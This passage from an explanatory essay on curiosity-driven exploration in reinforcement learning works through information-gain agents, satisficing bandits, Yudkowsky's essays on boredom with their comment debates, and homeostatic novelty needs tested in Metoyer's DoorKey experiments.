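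With 16 possible worlds, the agent could ask whether the real one is among the first eight, then halve the remaining set three more times. Each of the four questions yields 1 bit. It could instead ask about one world at a time. The first such question has a 1 in 16 chance of yielding 4 bits and otherwise yields 0.09 bits, for an average of 0.34. This takes about 8.4 questions on average, but the expected total is still 4 bits.

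The sum may not work out this way with other measures of learning. Viteri and colleagues give an example with 16 worlds, in which one action reveals all four bits at once and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. An agent rewarded for the total change in its probabilities would earn 1.875 for going straight from 16 worlds to one. It would earn 1 each time it halved the number of worlds, or 3 for three halvings, so it would choose the second action and learn less. An agent rewarded for the number of bits it learns would earn 4 from the first action and 3 from the second, so it would choose to learn everything.

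The ceiling limits how much information the agent expects to gain, but it can gain more in a single run. Suppose the agent gives one world a probability of 99% and another 1%. The entropy of its beliefs is only 0.08 bits, but if the unlikely world is the real one, finding out gives the agent 6.6 bits. An overconfident agent therefore expects to learn almost nothing, even when it is wrong.

### Why random noise earns nothing

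If every possible world contains the same fair coin, heads is equally likely in all of them. A toss leaves the agent's probabilities for those worlds unchanged, so the agent gains no information and earns nothing. The prediction-error agent earned 2,500 from 10,000 tosses.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares the information seeker with an *entropy-seeking agent*, whose reward is higher for less expected observations. Both are optimal in the long run in computable worlds where nothing is random. There, an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent doesn't know which world it is in, so every surprise teaches it something. If the world contains a fair coin, the entropy seeker gets 1 bit of reward per toss forever. The information seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, which would help if someone later gave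 it a task.

Observations can mix information with noise. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and a detector points to the right one 90% of the time. The first reading gives 0.53 bits on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12, and all the readings together can't give more than 1 bit. The agent tires of the detector because there is less left to learn from it, so it doesn't need to keep a tally of visits. But its uncertainty never falls to zero, so another reading always has some value, and the drive, though bounded, is not satiable.

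### Priors with no ceiling

The ceiling disappears if the prior's entropy is infinite, which can happen even though the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the possible worlds come in infinitely many groups. Group 1 has 4 equally likely worlds with a total probability of 1/2, group 2 has 16 with a total of 1/4, group 3 has 256 with a total of 1/8, and so on. Finding the right world within its group takes 2 bits in group 1, 4 in group 2 and 8 in group 3. The number of bits doubles with each group while the probability halves, so every group adds 1 bit to the expected total, which is therefore infinite.

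Orseau and colleagues focused on such a case. They considered every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with randomness, and based the prior on Solomonoff's *universal prior*, which gives more probability to things that a short program can produce. The universal prior has infinite entropy, according to a textbook exercise by Li and Vitányi that Leuenberger (2025) cites in a mailing list post, *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*.

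An agent whose expected total is infinite may still stop learning at some point. If nothing in the worlds is random, an agent that discovers it is in a world with prior probability p has gained exactly log₂(1/p) bits. For a world in group 3 that is 11 bits, 3 to find the group and 8 to find the world within it. The total is finite for every world, but no single upper limit covers them all. In a reply to Leuenberger, Aram Ebtekar argues that averages matter only when there are many independent samples, and says he would look instead at how likely a high value is. By that standard, the agent in the example is fairly easy to satisfy, since it has a 7 in 8 chance of needing at most 11 bits.

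An infinite expected total is still a problem for the designer, because an agent can't choose between two plans that both have one. Orseau and colleagues defined their agent for any prior over any countable set of worlds, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the expected total may not converge over unlimited time, and recommends either discounting or a prior with finite entropy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* instead gives the agent a finite lifetime.

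A different prior can restore the ceiling without ruling out any world. If the group probabilities fall by a factor of four instead of two (3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on), the entropy is about 4.1 bits. But the agent then starts out more sceptical of the larger groups. The probability of group 4, which has 65,536 worlds, falls from 6% to 1.2%.

The prior can also distort behaviour in ways unrelated to entropy. Leike studied a Bayesian agent that seeks ordinary reward, and constructed a prior under which leaving a particular policy would very probably mean zero reward forever. The agent follows that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, and so never learns whether leaving would really end its reward.

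A single unknown number can also provide unlimited information. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected total information about that chance grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, reaching about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. The total has no upper limit, but after 10,000 tosses the next one is expected to add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. If the chance of heads had to be a whole percentage, the total could never exceed 6.7 bits.

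Discounting usually makes the expected total finite, but not always. Sun and colleagues describe a supply of slot machines that grows extremely fast, in which each machine has more possible outcomes than the last, so an agent can learn more from it. The information available at each step then grows faster than any discount factor can shrink it. They think this suggests that the total information in the environment, or its growth rate, must have a limit.

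A changing world can also supply new uncertainty. Suppose a lamp in a distant room resets at random to on or off every 1,000 steps, and checking it takes 5 steps. If each possible history of the lamp counts as a different world, the agent can check once after each reset and gain 1 bit each time, forever, using 0.5% of its time. If the agent instead treats the lamp as a random device that works the same way in every world, the checks give it no information about which world it is in. The engineer decides between these cases when listing the possible worlds, much as the choice of states determines what is new to a count-based agent.

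### An alarm that may never ring

In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, the agent chooses once, at the start, between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. The entropy of this prior is 2 bits. Uncertainty about whether the alarm will ring contributes 1 bit. Uncertainty about when it will ring contributes the other, because it is 2 bits if the alarm rings, which has probability 1/2.

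A count-based agent plays with the display, and so does an agent whose reward is surprise, whatever its discount factor. An information seeker already knows how the display's random changes work, so it has nothing to learn from them. It can also hear the alarm, so it learns something even if it skips the inspection. The table shows the expected number of bits it has gained after a given number of opportunities for the alarm to ring.

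| Opportunities so far | Inspects at the start | Plays with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Inspecting is ahead at every finite point, so an information seeker with a limited lifetime or a discount factor inspects. Its preference can be weak, though. The alarm can ring every second step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 inspecting is worth about 1.96 bits and playing about 1.91. Any other reward for keeping the display on would reverse this preference if it were worth more than about 0.05 bits.

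Without discounting, every way of acting has an expected total of exactly 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspecting. Inspecting tells it at once what an agent at the display may never know for certain, because a silent alarm could still ring later. But after 20 silent opportunities, the agent at the display puts the chance of a later ring at about one in a million, which adds almost nothing to its entropy.

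Viteri and colleagues compare ways of exploring by how well they do in the worst possible world, so they count even a one-in-a-million chance that someone who trusts the prior might ignore. In a world where the alarm rings very late, silence is misleading for a very long time. Even for someone who cares only about averages, the tie hides a difference in when the agent learns, because an undiscounted total gives the same credit for a bit learned today and a bit learned in a century.

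The tie requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many worlds, each with nonzero probability, an agent that explores strictly better by their standard always has a higher undiscounted total.

### Bounded but not moderate

If an agent has no other reward and no penalty for its actions, it ranks them only by the information they bring, so a ceiling of 2 or 4 bits doesn't mean it will soon settle down. Suppose it is 99.9% sure which of two worlds it is in, which leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty. If the alternative were to gain nothing, it would use a city's electricity for a year to gain a thousandth of a bit.

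Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. This makes sense because a trapped agent can learn little more. Suppose a lever has a 50% chance of locking the agent in an empty room forever. Pulling it would reveal 1 bit, and the agent could learn 10 bits elsewhere. The agent expects to learn 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits if it pulls the lever first, and 11 if it pulls it last. So it learns everything else before pulling the lever. An agent that always has something else to learn may never pull it. But this caution protects only the agent's own chance to learn, not anyone its experiments might harm.

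In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reward-seeking agents whose performance is sure to approach the best possible in any computable environment. They show that, under an assumption about the environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To be sure of missing nothing, it has to keep exploring options that might turn out better, and some of them may be fatal.

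Penalizing an agent for acting is a more direct way to make it moderate. Suppose each reading of the 90% detector carries a penalty of a fixed number of bits, and the agent can stop at any time.

| Price per reading | When the agent stops | Average number of readings | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 bits | Before the first reading | 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 bits | When one answer leads by two readings | 2.4 | 98.8% |
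| 0.02 bits | When one answer leads by three readings | 3.7 | 99.9% |
| Free | Never | No limit | Approaches 100% |

With a penalty of 0.15 bits per reading, the agent always takes a second reading because it expects to gain 0.21 bits from it. If the two readings agree, only 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain, so even a perfect detector could not gain enough to offset the penalty. If they disagree, the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start and reads again.

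A penalty for each step also limits how long the agent explores. An agent that can stop at any time won't start a plan whose expected total penalty exceeds its expected information gain, and that gain can't exceed the prior's entropy. Its expected number of steps is therefore at most the entropy divided by the penalty per step. With 4 bits of entropy and a penalty of 0.1 bits per step, the limit is 40 steps, whatever the environment contains.

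This limit requires both a penalty for each step and a finite entropy. Without the penalty, the agent reads the detector forever. With the penalty but no ceiling on the entropy, a steady supply of new information can keep it busy indefinitely. At 0.1 bits per step, checking the distant lamp incurs a penalty of 0.5 bits and yields 1 bit, so the agent will keep checking it as long as it runs, though still for only 0.5% of its time.

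The engineer has to choose the penalty for each step, and the theory doesn't determine the right value. With such a penalty, every bit of information also still counts equally, including bits that an agent could ignore if it only needed a good option rather than the best one.

### Bonuses that fade as the agent learns

Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. Sun and colleagues' method considers every sequence of actions and observations up to some number of steps ahead. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, looking 10 steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁶ sequences, so practical agents approximate the calculation.

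*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* supplies some of the theory that earlier approximations lacked. It proves that bonuses based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is certain enough about how the environment and its rewards work. These bonuses reward the agent only for reducing uncertainty that more data can remove, not for encountering randomness that would remain however much data it collected.

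The fading matters when the agent also has a task, because a bonus that persists can permanently change which behaviour scores best. The paper also describes an agent that plans several steps ahead to gain information, using its learned model, whereas a well-known method from 2016 rewarded only the information from the next step. In the researchers' own tests, the planning agent did substantially better than the alternatives on tasks with rare rewards and on pure exploration tasks.

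Despite the proof, uncertainty is still hard to estimate. A common approach is to train several neural networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of what the agent has left to learn. If the networks keep disagreeing about something random, the bonus for it won't shrink.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related reward called *compression progress*. As Viteri and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a record of its observations and a program that compresses the record. When the agent improves the program, its reward is how many bits shorter the same record becomes.

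Suppose the record is 1,000 symbols that alternate between 0 and 1. Storing it takes 1,000 bits before the agent notices the pattern and perhaps 30 afterwards, so the reward for the discovery is 970. Another thousand alternating symbols would bring almost no reward, and a thousand random symbols would bring none, because no program can reliably shorten them. A music listener with this drive would tire of a whole style after learning its rules, however many of its songs they had yet to hear.

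Total compression progress can't exceed the uncompressed length of the record, but the record grows with every step. If the world kept producing new patterns that each saved 970 bits, the agent would receive reward forever. With information gain and a finite-entropy prior, the designer can calculate the limit before switching the agent on, whereas with compression progress the limit depends on what the agent later observes.

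The reward also depends on the agent's starting program and the language it uses to describe its observations. Viteri and colleagues construct an example with two buttons in which an agent can earn the highest possible total compression progress and still miss information that another agent would have gathered. They fix the language and the starting program before choosing the set of possible worlds. It is an open question whether the same failure occurs when the program already has a list of those worlds.

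## Stopping at the first good option among infinitely many

Unlike an information seeker, an agent that explores only to find something good can leave most of the world unexamined. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, study satisficing in a *bandit problem*, a standard model of choice named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. At each step the agent picks one option and receives its payoff. In their simplest example there are infinitely many options, each with a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent knows this but learns an option's payoff only by trying it.

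### Always a better one somewhere

Thompson sampling, a widely used method from 1933, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent has seen so far. With ten options, the agent soon tries them all and then keeps choosing the best one.

With infinitely many options, the agent never settles on one. If it finds an option with a reward of 0.98, infinitely many others have higher rewards, so the probability that this one is the best is zero. The agent tries something else, and it would do the same after finding a reward of 0.999. It never repeats an option, and its average reward is 0.5 per step, the same as an agent that picks at random.

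Thompson sampling includes no reward for novelty. The agent searches endlessly only because it aims to find the best option, yet it spends all its time on new options, just like an agent that earns a bonus for each new state and nothing for old ones.

A better search method wouldn't make finding the best option a realistic aim. If there are a million options and the agent has tried 100, the chance that it has tried the best one is at most one in 10,000, however it chose them.

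### Good enough

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, *satisficing Thompson sampling*, uses a tolerance, e. In the simple example, the agent keeps the first option whose reward is at least 1 − e and repeats it forever. Each new option meets this threshold with probability e, so the search takes 1/e tries on average.

The tolerance also determines how much the agent has to learn. With e = 0.1, the first acceptable option is the first one tried with probability 10%, the second with probability 9%, the third with probability 8.1%, and so on. The entropy of this distribution is 4.7 bits. Identifying the best of 1,000 options takes about 10 bits and the best of a million about 20, and the number of bits grows without limit as the number of options increases.

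The table adds the expected loss, which is the gap between the agent's payoff and 1 at each step, summed with a discount factor of 0.99. The losses come from a formula in Russo and Van Roy's proof.

| Tolerance e | Average number of tries | Bits to identify the option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keeps the first option) | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8.1 | 25.4 |
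| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 45.5 |
| 0 (Thompson sampling) | No limit | No limit | 50 |

Searching forever is exactly as bad as keeping the first option. An agent with a tolerance of 0.001 eventually finds an excellent option, but a reward of 1 received after 1,000 steps counts for only 0.00004, so the option is found too late to matter much.

The right tolerance therefore depends on how patient the agent is. Russo and Van Roy prove that setting the tolerance e to the square root of 1 minus the discount factor keeps the loss to at most 1/e. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tolerance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 10. At 0.9999, the tolerance is 0.01 and the loss is at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

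In the simple example this drive can be satisfied, and it stays satisfied. But the agent doesn't tire of anything. An option that gives a reward of 0.95 still gives 0.95 on the thousandth try, and the agent loses interest in new options because the one it has is good enough.

When payoffs are random, the agent stops trying new options gradually. If each option pays either 1 or 0, with its own fixed chance of paying, a run of wins suggests that the chance is high but doesn't prove it. The agent's probability of trying a new option then equals the probability that it hasn't yet met an acceptable one. With e = 0.1, that probability is about 11% after 20 wins in 20 tries of its first option, and about 0.5% after 50 wins in 50 tries.

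Russo and Van Roy ran simulations of both kinds with 250 options and a tolerance of 0.05. In the early steps, the satisficing agent's loss per step shrank much faster than Thompson sampling's.

Another simulation had a website choose among 400 advertisements over 50 steps. Each advertisement's revenue depended partly on features it shared with others, such as a celebrity's picture, and partly on the advertisement itself. The satisficing agent earned an average of 1.21 per step, compared with 0.67 for Thompson sampling. A version that satisficed but ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so most of the gain came from combining satisficing with generalising across advertisements.

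### The fewest bits for a good enough choice

*Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest average number of bits needed to describe something with no more than a given amount of error. A compressed photograph, for example, takes up less space because it leaves out detail that few viewers would miss.

The same calculation works for choices. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of 16 doors. Always opening the right door takes 4 bits of information. Opening it three times out of four takes at least 2.2 bits, and opening it half the time takes at least 1.05. Accepting a miss one time in four therefore cuts the information needed by nearly half.

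A hand-picked target can require more information than an agent needs. In the endless bandit, identifying the first option in the top tenth takes 4.7 bits, but an agent that accepts any option in the top tenth needs only 3.3, because it doesn't have to learn which one came first.

Counting bits also leaves out how much reward the agent gives up to get them. Russo and Van Roy note that bits sent down a telephone line all cost the same, but an agent may have to give up a lot of reward to learn one thing and almost none to learn another. Their general limit on the loss therefore depends on both the number of bits and the reward given up for each.

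*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) lets the agent choose its own target. The designer sets a single number, β, for how much a shortfall in reward matters compared with a bit of learning. At every step, the agent uses what it has learned about its options to find the target that minimises the bits it would still need to learn plus β times the squared shortfall. With β = 100, eliminating a shortfall of 0.1 is worth up to 100 × 0.1² = 1 bit.

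Arumugam and Van Roy tested this on problems with 50 and 250 options and random payoffs. With a very small β, the agent behaved almost at random, and with a very large one, it did Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it found the best option sooner than Thompson sampling did. They suggest that if the target allows a shortfall smaller than the gap between the best and second-best options, it is easier to learn but still picks out the best one.

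The right β can be hard to know in advance because the useful range differs from problem to problem. The tests also used only ten random runs for each setting.

*The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) has a section called "The Curse of Curiosity" about environments so rich that identifying them completely would take a huge or even infinite number of bits of information. An agent learning Go on a phone, for instance, might do better to accept much weaker play in exchange for a far easier learning problem.

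The paper also improves how the agent gathers information. Thompson sampling picks an option only if that option might be the best, so it would never pick one that gives no reward but reveals which of the others gives the most. The newer method can pick such an option because it compares the reward the agent gives up with the information it gains about its target.

### When the standard is wrong

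A fixed standard works only if the designer knows roughly how large the payoffs can be. If payoffs ranged only from 0 to 0.8 and the standard were 0.9, no option would pass, so the agent would search forever and receive an average of 0.4 per step. With a standard of 0.7, it would find an acceptable option after an average of eight tries and then receive about 0.75 per step.

A standard can also be far too easy to meet. If payoffs ran from 0 to 10, about 91% of options would meet a standard of 0.9, so the agent would usually keep the first one it tried.

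Russo and Van Roy have a version for finite sets of options that defines the standard relative to the best payoff the agent thinks likely. The designer then doesn't need to know the best payoff, but the agent still needs reasonable beliefs about the range of payoffs.

An agent that satisfices also learns little beyond what it was looking for. After ten tries it knows the rewards of ten options, which won't help much if the designer later gives it a different task. If one option in 1,000 also leads to a medical discovery that doesn't affect the option's reward, an agent that stops after ten tries has about a 1% chance of finding such an option.

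Like an R-MAX agent, an agent that has settled on an option can miss a later change in the world. Both the endless bandit and Arumugam and Van Roy's first method rest on the assumption that the options don't change.

A designer who doubts that the world is fixed could make the agent try a new option once every 100 steps. An agent that earns 0.95 per step would lose about 0.45 on each trial, or 0.0045 per step on average. But the agent's standard for a good enough option would also have to rise when the options improve, or the agent would see better options and ignore them.

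Russo and Van Roy call their work a very preliminary step. They expect satisficing to matter even more in problems where an action changes what the agent can do next, as a move in a game does, but they found it difficult to extend their results to such problems.

### Would people lose anything by being satisfied?

An agent whose only goal is reward succeeds if it forever repeats an option that yields 0.95. *In Praise of Boredom*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), argues that a similar outcome would be a disaster for people. Yudkowsky thought losing any one of three human qualities, boredom, sympathy or consciousness, would remove most of the value of the future.

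Yudkowsky was answering the idea that every agent with a goal has to explore and will therefore sometimes get bored. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would work hard to find better methods, always using the best one it had found so far. As further thinking brought smaller improvements, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips the same way.

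In his view, people are different because they want novelty for its own sake. The desire may have evolved because exploring was useful, but people now seek novelty even when it isn't useful, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. Beings without that desire might spend their whole lives replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found.

One commenter objected that boredom is useful to almost any agent, because an agent that keeps looking in the same place searches badly. On this view, the paperclip machine stops being bored only because it has run out of things to find, and designers don't need to build boredom in.

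The bandit problem with infinitely many options supports Yudkowsky on this point. A satisficing agent switches between options for about ten tries, which looks like boredom, and then settles on one permanently although infinitely many remain untried. If boredom serves a search, it ends when the search ends. In a changing world it would last longer, but only while checking for changes was still useful.

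Real people have a further reason to move on, because their payoffs fall with repetition. If an option's payoff fell by 10% with each repeat, one that started at 0.95 would be down to about 0.45 by the seventh repeat, which is below the average for an untried option. Such a person would do badly by settling, even if they cared only about enjoyment. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that something would be missing even if people changed themselves so that the enjoyment never faded.

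His example of such a change comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which he discusses in an earlier essay, *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A character called Peer exists as software and can alter his own mind. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky found this horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

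### How much there is to learn

People who want to keep learning need a lasting supply of things worth learning. Yudkowsky admits that learning "uses up fun". People can learn general ideas from their first Rubik's Cube, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. A second cube is still a challenge, but they learn less from it, and they probably won't learn anything as fundamental from a larger cube.

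A cleverer person learns faster and so exhausts a given set of problems sooner, but can also take on problems that were previously too hard. Yudkowsky expects the gain in new problems to outweigh the loss of old ones. He supports this with the result that no single program can compute, for every program size, the longest time a program of that size can run before stopping. He takes this to suggest that new insights never run out, though he calls the argument inconclusive.

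The endless supply of mathematical facts is at most suggestive, because there may not be endlessly many that anyone would enjoy learning. One commenter couldn't see how solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem would be any better than making another table leg.

Memory may also set a limit. Another commenter pointed out that a digital mind with a fixed number of bits would eventually run out of new experiences. As with the light switches, that could take a very long time.

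### Whose boredom?

Several replies to both essays questioned whether most people share Yudkowsky's taste. One commenter, whom others address as Robin, said that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status it brings. Others answered that these people's lives are more varied than they look from a distance, since few people eat the same meal every day.

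Another commenter mentioned people who happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times. They might notice finer details each time, or enjoy the variety of playing against friends. But someone else objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. Yudkowsky similarly writes in his essay that a slight change in the colour of the pixels doesn't make a game level new.

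Some commenters defended Peer, arguing that a woodworker might find something unexpected in the 89,402nd leg, or try forever to make a perfect one. One wrote that if Peer has wired himself to get complete satisfaction from table legs, then he gets it, and there is nothing wrong with that. The central disagreement is whether satisfaction is all that matters. If it is, Peer has lost nothing, but if other things matter too, his contentment can't show that he is well off.

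The later post *Against Against Boredom* objects to editing boredom out of people. A comment on the post compares boredom with pain. People can be spared pain without losing the ability to feel it, and a world with enough interesting things in it could likewise keep boredom away without altering anyone's mind. That solution depends on a steady supply of interesting things, which a world that satisfied Peer wouldn't need.

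Wei Dai's 2009 post *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* raises a problem for treating boredom as a guide to value. Most people wouldn't pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, or to save 100 strangers as to save one. People call the first reaction boredom and the second a failure to grasp large numbers. A defender of boredom could reply that each stranger has a separate life to lose, while the hundredth showing gives the same viewer the same film. But the comparison shows that weaker interest in something doesn't prove that it has less value.

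Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that interest in familiar things recovers with time. Strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time, the commenter wrote, but it isn't obvious that they keep getting worse. Someone with 26 favourite foods that each took six months to regain their appeal could eat a different one every week without ever needing a new one.

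## A need for novelty that refills

Engineers can give an agent a single need for novelty that any discovery reduces and that builds up again with time, as hunger does after a meal. Such an agent can be satisfied for now even when there is plenty it has never seen. Under a count-based bonus, by contrast, an unseen state always earns the full reward.

### Reward as relief

The idea comes from physiology. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which an animal's body keeps things such as temperature and glucose near their set points. They measure the animal's total need by how far it is from all its set points together. The reward for an event, called a *homeostatic reward*, is the amount by which the event reduces that total need.

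For example, let total need be the square of the distance from the set point, and let an animal eat 2 units of food. If it was 8 units short, its need falls from 64 to 36, so the reward is 28. If it was 4 units short, the reward is 12. If it was only 1 unit short, it overshoots by 1 and the reward is 0. If it was already at its set point, the reward is −4. The value of the same food therefore depends on how much the animal needs it.

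Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards that have a matching system of regulation in the body, and they name novelty as one that lacks such a system. They saw including it as a key challenge for the future. An engineer who gives a machine a need for novelty that refills is therefore making a design choice rather than copying a known feature of animals.

### Why relief can't exceed the need

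When we add up an animal's homeostatic rewards, the intermediate levels of need cancel. If its total need goes from 64 to 36, rises to 49 while it looks for more food, and then falls to 16 and 0, the rewards are 28, −13, 33 and 16, which add up to 64.

With D₀ for the need at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the need after each step, the sum over T steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D at step T − 1, minus D at step T).

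The sum is *telescoping*, which means that every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first need minus the last one remains. Need can't be negative, so the net reward can't exceed the first need, D₀, however long the animal lives. An animal that eats a thousand meals is rewarded at every one, but it loses about as much reward as its hunger returns between meals.

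The cancelling also means that without a discount factor only the beginning and the end matter. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a one-hour walk in the hills, where a later descent can make up for any climb. An animal that wandered close to death and came back would score as well as one that stayed healthy throughout.

With a discount factor γ, the total becomes D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …). It still can't exceed D₀, but every moment of need now lowers it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an animal that removes a need of 64 at the first step gets 64, while one that waits until the hundredth step gets about 24. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps discounted need lowest.

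*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a more general mathematical problem. It also covers a version that counts only deviations in one direction, which suits novelty better if too little of it is bad but too much does no harm.

The total reward is capped only if relief is the only reward. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for each bite of tasty food. If each bite is 2 units and the bonus is 12, the simulated animal keeps eating until it is 2 units past its set point, where the bonus just offsets the discomfort of another bite. Each time it burns off some food, it can eat again and collect another bonus, so its total reward has no limit. Adding an ordinary novelty bonus to a need for novelty would remove the cap in the same way.

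### One new view every 16 steps

Metoyer built a need for novelty into agents that move around a small grid. The agent sees a square of 7 by 7 cells. Its need for exploration is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount at every step, and falls by 0.1 whenever the agent sees a view it hasn't yet seen in the current episode. Total need is the square of this number, so it starts at 0.25.

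If the need grows by 1/160 per step, one new view offsets 16 steps of growth. The table shows what other rates require in an episode of 640 steps.

| Growth per step | Steps that one new view makes up for | New views needed to hold the need level | Steps from 0 to the ceiling with no new views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| 1/160 | 16 | 40 | 160 |
| 1/40 | 4 | 160 | 40 |
| 1/20 | 2 | 320 | 20 |

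The value of a new view depends on the need. At a growth rate of 1/160, a new view earns about 0.18 when the need is at its ceiling, 0.085 when it is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.1. When the need is 0, a new view earns nothing. A fresh supply of views can't raise the total relief much, because the agent can't relieve more need than has built up. In this respect the agent is like the eater whose fullness falls by the same amount every hour.

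The need never stays satisfied, because it grows again at the next step. An agent with nothing else to do would therefore look for a new view at every step. But if it let the need build up for 16 steps before relieving it, its discounted total reward would be only about 0.003 lower, so almost any other reward would be enough to make it take breaks from seeking new views.

The cap limits how much reward the agent can collect, but not how many new views it needs. At one view every 16 steps, an agent that never forgot a view would need 62,500 new ones every million steps. If finding a new view takes 2 steps, the agent spends an eighth of its time searching for new views forever. If finding one takes 16 steps or more, the agent spends all its time searching.

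An agent in a finite world runs out of new views. If an episode of 640 steps had only 30 views, an agent that spaced them 16 steps apart would see the last one after 480 steps. The need would reach its ceiling about 80 steps later and stay there until the episode ended. Because the need can't rise any further, familiar actions all earn zero, so this reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one familiar place to another even when its need is greatest.

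The unmet need also has a limited effect on the agent's total. Starting from 0.25, the discounted total can't go above 0.25 or below −0.75, so meeting the need at once and forever adds at most 1 compared with never meeting it. Solving the task in Metoyer's grid earns almost 1. Although the demand for new views never ends, at this scale it affects the total about as much as solving the task once.

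### Does the need make an agent explore?

Metoyer tested these agents on a task called DoorKey, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They all learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes an agent's behaviour in small steps. Metoyer pre-registered the later rounds of experiments, writing down predictions and tests before each one.

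In one test, the agents had only a need for exploration and the reward for the task. Metoyer compared them with agents that got the 1/√n novelty bonus, with the count for each view restarting every episode. Each kind of agent had 20 training runs on an 8 by 8 grid. Metoyer also tested the trained agents on a 16 by 16 grid, which they had not trained on.

| Agent | Small grid: runs that solved the task | Small grid: average success | Large grid: runs that solved the task | Large grid: average success |
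|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 17 of 20 | 70% | 8 of 20 | 58% |
| Need, slow refill (1/640) | 11 of 20 | 39% | 6 of 20 | 33% |
| Need, fast refill (1/160) | 0 of 20 | 6% | 0 of 20 | 1% |

The average success covers 25 checks during training, so it also reflects how quickly the agents learned. On this measure, the novelty bonus was significantly better in all four comparisons. For the slow refill, the number of solved runs is weaker evidence. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as 17 against 11 would occur by chance about one time in 25. A gap as large as the 8 against 6 on the large grid would occur more than one time in three, so that difference was not significant.

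Metoyer did not test why the need worked less well, but it may be satisfied too early. About five or six new views bring it from its starting value of 0.5 to zero, while the shortest solution takes 17 steps in a typical layout. At the slow refill rate, the agent may therefore stop gaining from exploration before it finds the way through the door.

That can't explain why the faster refill did even worse, but the weight on the need might. To make the comparison fair, Metoyer scaled the need so that a randomly acting agent would earn as much from it as from the novelty bonus. This multiplied the need by 1.2 at the slow rate and 7.4 at the fast one. At the fast rate, always meeting the need was then worth about 7.4 more than never meeting it, while reaching the goal was worth less than 1. A smaller weight might have worked better.

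### Paying for the key and the door

Metoyer's main design had two more needs, one for picking something up and one for opening or closing a door. Both also started at 0.5, and a single pick-up or door change reduced the matching need to zero. With a growth rate of 1/160, agents with all three needs solved the small grid in all 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with only the task reward.

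Refilling needs may not explain this result, because the agent was rewarded for steps towards the goal. It earned about 0.25 the first time it picked up the key and again the first time it opened the door, so the designer had in effect told it what to do. To separate the two explanations, Metoyer trained agents whose needs never refilled, so each step earned a reward only once.

Agents without refill first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 training steps, compared with 312,000 for agents with a refill rate of 1/160. If refilling needs had hurried the agents along, the agents without refill should have been slower. The fastest learners, at 222,000 steps, had the slowest refill. Once they had learned the task, all the agents finished it in about 20 steps. All four of Metoyer's predictions about urgency failed, and Metoyer concluded that the advantage had come mainly from the rewards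 for the key and the door.

### Feeding one need and neglecting two

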